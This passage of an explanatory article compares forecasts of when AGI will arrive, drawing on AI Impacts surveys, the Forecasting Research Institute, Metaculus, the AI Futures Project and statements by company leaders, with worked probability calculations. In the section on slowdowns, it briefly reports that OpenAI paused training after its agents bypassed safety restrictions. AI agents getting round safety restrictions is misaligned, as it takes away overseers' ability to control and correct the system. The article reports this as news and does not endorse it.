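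| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts kept its questions almost the same throughout, but its sample changed. The first two rounds invited authors from two machine learning conferences, and the 2024 round invited authors from five conferences and a journal. Another team's 2019 survey doesn't belong in the series because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, it changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

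AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. It had sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it could use 1,580. Grace's team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team recruited from.

The same researchers gave a much later date when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automatable. Their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in the 2023 survey by saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question was about when machines could do every job, not when employers would use them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation.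 Grace's team has no clear explanation for the gap. It seems most likely that many respondents don't have a settled forecast and react to whatever the question brings to mind.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

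In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance that it will be by 2047.

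The often-quoted 2050 date for a 50% chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts consider 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by any year is that 80% multiplied by the chance of AGI by that year if it arrives this century. For 2050, that is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
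| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

This calculation is only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does come before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 20%, 40% and 30%, and the median of those is 30%. Finding the exact median would require each person's answers.

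On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's social impact by 2040 would be at least as great as agriculture's, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them apparently expect AI to transform society without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and revise them at any time. In 2020 its median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. A separate question about "weakly general AI", which has easier tests, showed August 2028.

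The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts with a model of how AI could speed up AI research. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who both helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. The group updates its forecasts every quarter, so press reports can be out of date. On 12 October 2026, for example, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported as new a revision that Kokotajlo had made in January.

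The group had published a newer forecast on 2 April. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, gives 2028 as Kokotajlo's date in that update. That date is for an "automated coder", an AI that could do an AI company's programming in place of its staff, not for AGI. Such a system could still be unable to run a charity or teach the saxophone, so comparing 2028 with 2034 does not show how far his AGI forecast has moved.

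### Company leaders and the September 2026 paper

The shortest timelines generally come from people who run AI companies. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years. Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching his more demanding standard, a "country of geniuses", within ten years. Few company leaders give both a probability and a definition, so their statements are hard to compare with the surveys.

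In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on AI systems that improve themselves. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported the group's view that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Hinton and Bengio do not run AI companies, which makes their agreement with company insiders notable. But the extrapolation covers only one kind of work, and the group did not give a probability of AGI.

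### Why the estimates differ

Different definitions explain some of the spread. An automated coder could arrive years before a system that beats nearly all professionals in every office job. But more demanding definitions sometimes come with earlier dates. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, and its respondents said 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves physical work out, yet its experts imply about 2057. Metaculus's criteria for a general AI system also include robotics, and its date is the earliest of the three.

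A question's wording can affect the answer even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that a change in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The dates 2042 and 2050 are only eight years apart, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models. But they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI, and they spend their days with colleagues who made the same choice. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so people who already expect AGI soon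 may be more likely to take part.

Financial interest is also a fair reason to discount an executive's predicted date for AGI, particularly before a fundraising round. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He also thought that warnings about danger helped companies present themselves as the only ones who could be trusted with AI. But financial interest doesn't explain as well why Altman told staff in September 2026 that he was open to slowing OpenAI's development, or why Amodei publicly called for a slowdown that same month, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr. Academics have interests too, since the belief that scaling will fail helps to justify funding for other research.

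The forecasts were also made at different times in a fast-moving field. AI Impacts' latest respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before GPT-6 Astra. In late November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so the proof is not evidence of AGI, but it would probably have changed some answers if either group had known about it.

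### Forecasts and deliberate slowdowns

AI Impacts asks the researchers it surveys to assume that science continues undisrupted. This condition appears before the forecast dates in the abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, but people who quote the dates usually leave it out. A respondent who thought governments were likely to halt AI development in 2030 was supposed to ignore that possibility. Forecasters who extend a trend in compute or test scores make the same assumption unless they correct for possible disruptions.

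The assumption looked safer in 2024 than it does now. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents had bypassed safety restrictions. It also postponed the release of a more powerful model. More than 1,250 researchers and executives signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that the world may need more time and lacks the tools to get it. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind among the signatories' employers.

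These pauses have been far too short to change forecasts much. OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by November. A coordinated slowdown lasting years would change them more, but one expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that arranging it could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

Forecasters can account for a possible slowdown by estimating how likely it is and how much it would reduce the chance of AGI by a given date. For example, if the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40% without a long slowdown and 10% with one, and a long slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If the chance of a long slowdown were 50%, the overall chance would be 25%. Forecasters who expect AGI soon would therefore lower their estimates if they strongly expected political action, but they wouldn't move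 to long timelines unless they thought the slowdown would be nearly certain and nearly complete.

### The record of earlier forecasts

No one has a record of successfully predicting AGI, so forecasters can be judged only on smaller predictions and on how their dates have moved. Many expected slower progress than occurred. Over six years, Metaculus's date for AGI became about 30 years earlier. If its forecasters had weighed the evidence well in 2020, their dates should have been about as likely to move later as earlier, and each year without AGI should have pushed them slightly later. A long run of moves toward earlier dates suggests that they kept underestimating progress.

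In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress that experts had expected over eight months had already happened.

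Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, so AI seems to have reached this milestone early.

Other forecasts were too early. Musk's five-year prediction, which Reese mentioned in 2019, expired in 2024 without AGI by most definitions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2034 because progress had been slower than he expected. The investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, grades his own annual predictions. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, according to Lee. His last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so it may be impossible to grade.

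The shift towards earlier dates looks less steady over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, reposted 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts date, 2042, is in the same range, though for a harder target, since the earlier survey asked only about most human professions.

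Expertise may not help much in predicting distant dates. Breezyscroll mentions research from 2012 that found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than other people's. Forecasting is difficult partly because abilities can appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models becoming much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have missed that improvement. Such surprises are a reason to give a wide range of dates, both earlier and later, since an expected jump can also fail to happen.

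### Which numbers make AGI a serious possibility

Sutskever gave no probability for near-term AGI in 2018. Researchers as a group already took the possibility seriously, if "near-term" means within ten years. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years. It had not arrived by 2025, which is consistent with a 10% forecast.

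The table puts later forecasts on a ten-year scale. Two rows are rough because they assume that the probability grows evenly between the years for which respondents gave figures.

| Forecast | Target | Chance within about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | About 22% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Beating top professionals at non-physical work | About 15% |
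| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Above 50% |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% |

The 76% from the AAAI survey cannot go in this table, because a view about scaling does not imply any particular chance of AGI by 2036. The 66% of Cybernews respondents who thought AGI was here or at most five years away cannot go in either, because that figure is a share of people rather than a probability. A researcher who names a date may be only slightly more confident in it than in the alternatives.

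Whether a 15% chance of AGI is "serious" depends on its consequences. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Portfolio. If that figure also applied to AGI arriving within ten years, a 15% chance of AGI would mean a 1.5% chance of disaster. That is half of Müller's 3%, though a modest research programme could still be worth funding. A 3% chance of disaster would require a 30% chance of AGI. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI well above 30%, but the Institute's experts do not put it above that level.
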